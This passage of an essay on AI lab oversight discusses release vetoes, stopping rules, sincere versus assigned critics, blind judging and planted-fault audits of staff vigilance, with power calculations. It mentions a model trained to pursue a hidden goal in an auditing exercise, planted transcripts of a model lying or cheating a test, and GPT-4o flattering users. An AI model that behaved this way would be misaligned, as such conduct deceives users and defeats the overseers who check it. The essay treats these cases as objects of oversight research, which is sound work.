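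Anthropic will also commission a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. This could catch a skipped test, but staff can follow every procedure and still misjudge the model. A new Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits, and the Future of Life Institute's panel similarly warned against treating them as a box-ticking exercise.

### Who can stop a release

A critic who can only publish objections needs someone else to act on them. The Navy gave the power to hold back a submarine to technical staff who were not responsible for cost or schedule, but no leading AI lab seems to have an equivalent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but the board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

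Other labs have similar arrangements. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which advises them on dangerous models. The Index could not establish who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases.

An independent team would need its own budget, which NASA's safety offices lacked. It would also need members who expect less of the model than its makers do, since the valve experiment suggests that optimism alone can keep a failing product going. But a team with a veto could be too cautious, because people would blame it for a disaster it allowed, while few would notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. Publishing its reasons for each delay would let others judge whether it was asking for too much proof.

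Labs can also decide in advance what would make them stop. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) compared several ways to keep people from putting more money into a failing product. One of the most effective was to set a minimum target beforehand and change policy if the product missed it. Judging people by how they made a decision, whatever its outcome, also helped.

A medical trial shows how such a rule can overcome widespread belief. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Many doctors were so sure this saved lives that some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. The independent board that monitored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set a limit for harm as well as for benefit before looking at any results. In April 1989 it recommended stopping two of the drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those two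 drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

Doctors could see the drugs working as intended, which made the harm harder to suspect. Similarly, admirers of Claude may see it solve a hard problem and assume it must also be safe. But the trial's board could count deaths, whereas researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model has good values. Labs can still set numbers in advance for some decisions. For example, Anthropic could have decided before the Opus 4.6 survey how many of the 16 staff would have to raise an alarm for it to treat the threshold as crossed.

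The Index's reviewers complain that the labs' thresholds are rarely numerical and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety case now applies only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace. This may be true, but the rule then depends on what executives believe about their rivals, and in a close race they can almost always find a reason to continue.

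A written rule is not enough if the project's supporters apply it, as Lafarge's managers did with their factory. In the heart trial, people who weren't treating the patients compared the number of deaths with the limit.

### Assigned and sincere critics

Some companies ask one person to argue against a plan, a role named after the Catholic Church's devil's advocate. The Church's own experience is hard to interpret. Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the devil's advocate's role in 1983 and later canonized 482 saints, far more than any pope before him. But he also wanted more saints and had lowered the number of miracles required for sainthood, so nobody can tell how many of them the devil's advocate would have stopped under the old rules.

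Experiments give clearer evidence that sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) had people discuss a problem with a dissenter who was either sincere or openly assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters led people to produce more and better ideas, even compared with assigned advocates who were known to hold the view they argued. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

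One likely reason is that people can dismiss an assigned critic as playing a part. They may also feel they have heard the other side, which makes them more confident in the original plan. A lab that assigned an admirer of Claude to attack it could end up with both problems.

An assigned critic can still be better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement. The groups that sought agreement were happier with their decisions, though, so a team's satisfaction with a release meeting is weak evidence that it examined the model well.

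Isabelle Royer uses the term "exit champion" for someone who looks for hard evidence that a project should end and presses senior managers to act on it, unlike a devil's advocate, who opposes the project on principle. Royer argues that this person needs to know the project well and have enough credibility to challenge its supporters. Her evidence comes from a few failed projects, so it can't show how often exit champions succeed or how often they end projects that would have worked.

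A good sceptic for an AI lab to appoint would be a respected engineer who has worked closely on the model and has real doubts about it. Colleagues couldn't easily dismiss that person as an outsider or a rival. But a lab that hires and promotes only believers loses this safeguard, because it has no sincere sceptic to appoint.

### Surveys and blind tests

An anonymous survey can reveal when many people have doubts and each thinks they are alone. Anthony Ong and David Weiss (2000) asked students who had cheated on a test whether they had cheated. When the answers were anonymous, 74% admitted it, compared with 25% when the researchers knew who they were and promised to keep the answers confidential. Lab staff would have less to be ashamed of, but a promise of confidentiality may not reassure them either.

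The survey should also avoid the leading wording and one-sided follow-up of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey. An outside organisation could hold the responses, though in a team of 16 a manager may still recognise someone's writing.

None of this changes the answers of sincere admirers, who will say the same thing anonymously as in a meeting. Hiding the model's name might change their answers. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others didn't. On average, those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Expecting a treatment to work can affect how a doctor interprets an unclear symptom, so they may have exaggerated without lying.

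A lab could remove the model's name from transcripts before staff judge how serious a fault is. People who use Claude every day may recognise its style, so the lab might also need to paraphrase the answers. Paraphrasing would be difficult if the fault was in the tone, as it was when GPT-4o flattered its users. Blind judging would work better for code or for records of what an agent did.

### Testing a lab for reverence

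To find out whether admiration makes staff miss or excuse faults, a lab or an outside auditor would first have to measure admiration. Psychologists often measure how strongly people identify with an organisation by using a list of statements developed by Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, including one about feeling personally insulted when the organisation is criticised. An auditor could ask about Anthropic and Claude separately, since someone may be devoted to only one of them. Other questions could measure awe, affection and moral deference, for example by asking whether employees would assume they were wrong if Claude disagreed with them on a moral question.

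The auditor should also plant real faults and record who reports them, because people asked to imagine finding a problem greatly overestimate how often they would report it. One transcript might show the model telling a subtle lie, and another might show it passing a test by cheating. Each person should get a random selection, so that admirers don't get harder faults than sceptics. The auditor would also need to compare people with similar jobs and experience, since admirers may use the model more and be better at spotting its faults.

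Labs can practically test oversight by planting faults in a model for reviewers to find. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the goal, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. The teams had been asked to look for something wrong, so the exercise tested their skill more than their willingness to report an unwelcome discovery.

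Staff may look harder than usual if they know that faults are coming. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search pictures for particular objects. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An auditor should therefore plant few faults and spread them over months. Airport security similarly inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of bags, which also keeps screeners alert.

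The lab should tell staff in advance that it plants faults, though not when, and promise not to use the results in performance reviews. Otherwise the test could damage the trust that makes people report real problems. Someone must also keep a list of the planted faults so that nobody releases one by accident.

The auditor could randomly assign half the staff to comment on the transcripts under their own names and the other half anonymously. Comparing the two sets of comments would help separate fear from admiration.

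| What the auditor finds | Likely obstacle | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| People mention the fault anonymously but not under their names | Fear or pressure from colleagues | Protected channels, action against retaliation |
| Admirers miss or excuse the fault even anonymously, while sceptics report it | Admiration for the model | Blind judging, outside testers, sincere critics |
| Admirers and sceptics miss it equally often | Lack of time or skill, or a very difficult fault | More time, training, better tests |
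| People report it and managers do nothing | Managers' beliefs, competition or money | Stopping rules, a team with a veto |

The second result would still be only a correlation, because nobody can randomly assign people to admire Claude. The auditor could strengthen the case by also changing the model's name on identical transcripts. If admirers excused a fault only under Claude's name, a difference in skill couldn't explain it.

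### How many people the test would need

Suppose that 60% of sceptics report a planted fault and only 45% of admirers do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using the usual 5% limit for false alarms, an auditor would need about 173 people in each group. The standard formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p is their average, 0.525. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.384 and 0.588, which add up to 1.972. Its square is 3.89, and dividing that by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 173.

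The test would therefore need 346 people. Anthropic could run it across the company, but probably not within the small teams that test a model before release. With 20 people in each group, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 15%. For an 80% chance, the gap would have to be much larger, such as 60% against 18%. A lab that tested 40 people and found no significant difference would learn very little about whether reverence was a problem.

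Giving each person several faults reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who reports one fault is more likely to report another. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2, ten faults per person provide as much information as about 3.6 separate people would. The auditor would then need about 49 people in each group, and adding more faults would never bring that number below about 35.

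Testing the same people under both conditions can reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose each person judges two equally serious faults, one labeled as Claude's and one as an obscure model's. If 20% of people would report only the obscure model's fault and 5% only Claude's, 85 people in total would be enough to detect the difference. But participants might guess the purpose of the test and deliberately judge Claude more harshly.

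A survey needs more respondents if it protects their privacy. In one method, each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular yes was prompted by the coin or the question, but researchers can still estimate the true percentage. Distinguishing 60% from 45% this way would take about 505 people in each group.

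| Design | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Admirers and sceptics, one fault each | 346 |
| Admirers and sceptics, ten faults each | 98 |
| Each person judges one fault under each name | 85 |
| Admirers and sceptics, with answers hidden by a coin flip | 1,010 |

An outside auditor could run the same test at several labs and combine the results, which would make up for small teams. The labs would have to agree to use similar faults, and might be more willing to if the auditor didn't publish a ranking.

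A small team can still learn something from a single planted fault if nobody reports it. Suppose 60% of testers elsewhere report a fault, but all eight members of one team stay silent. If each of them independently had the same 60% chance of reporting it, all eight would stay silent less than once in a thousand tests. The lab wouldn't know from this result whether the team was afraid, overworked or too fond of the model, but it would have good reason to ask someone else to test the model before releasing it.
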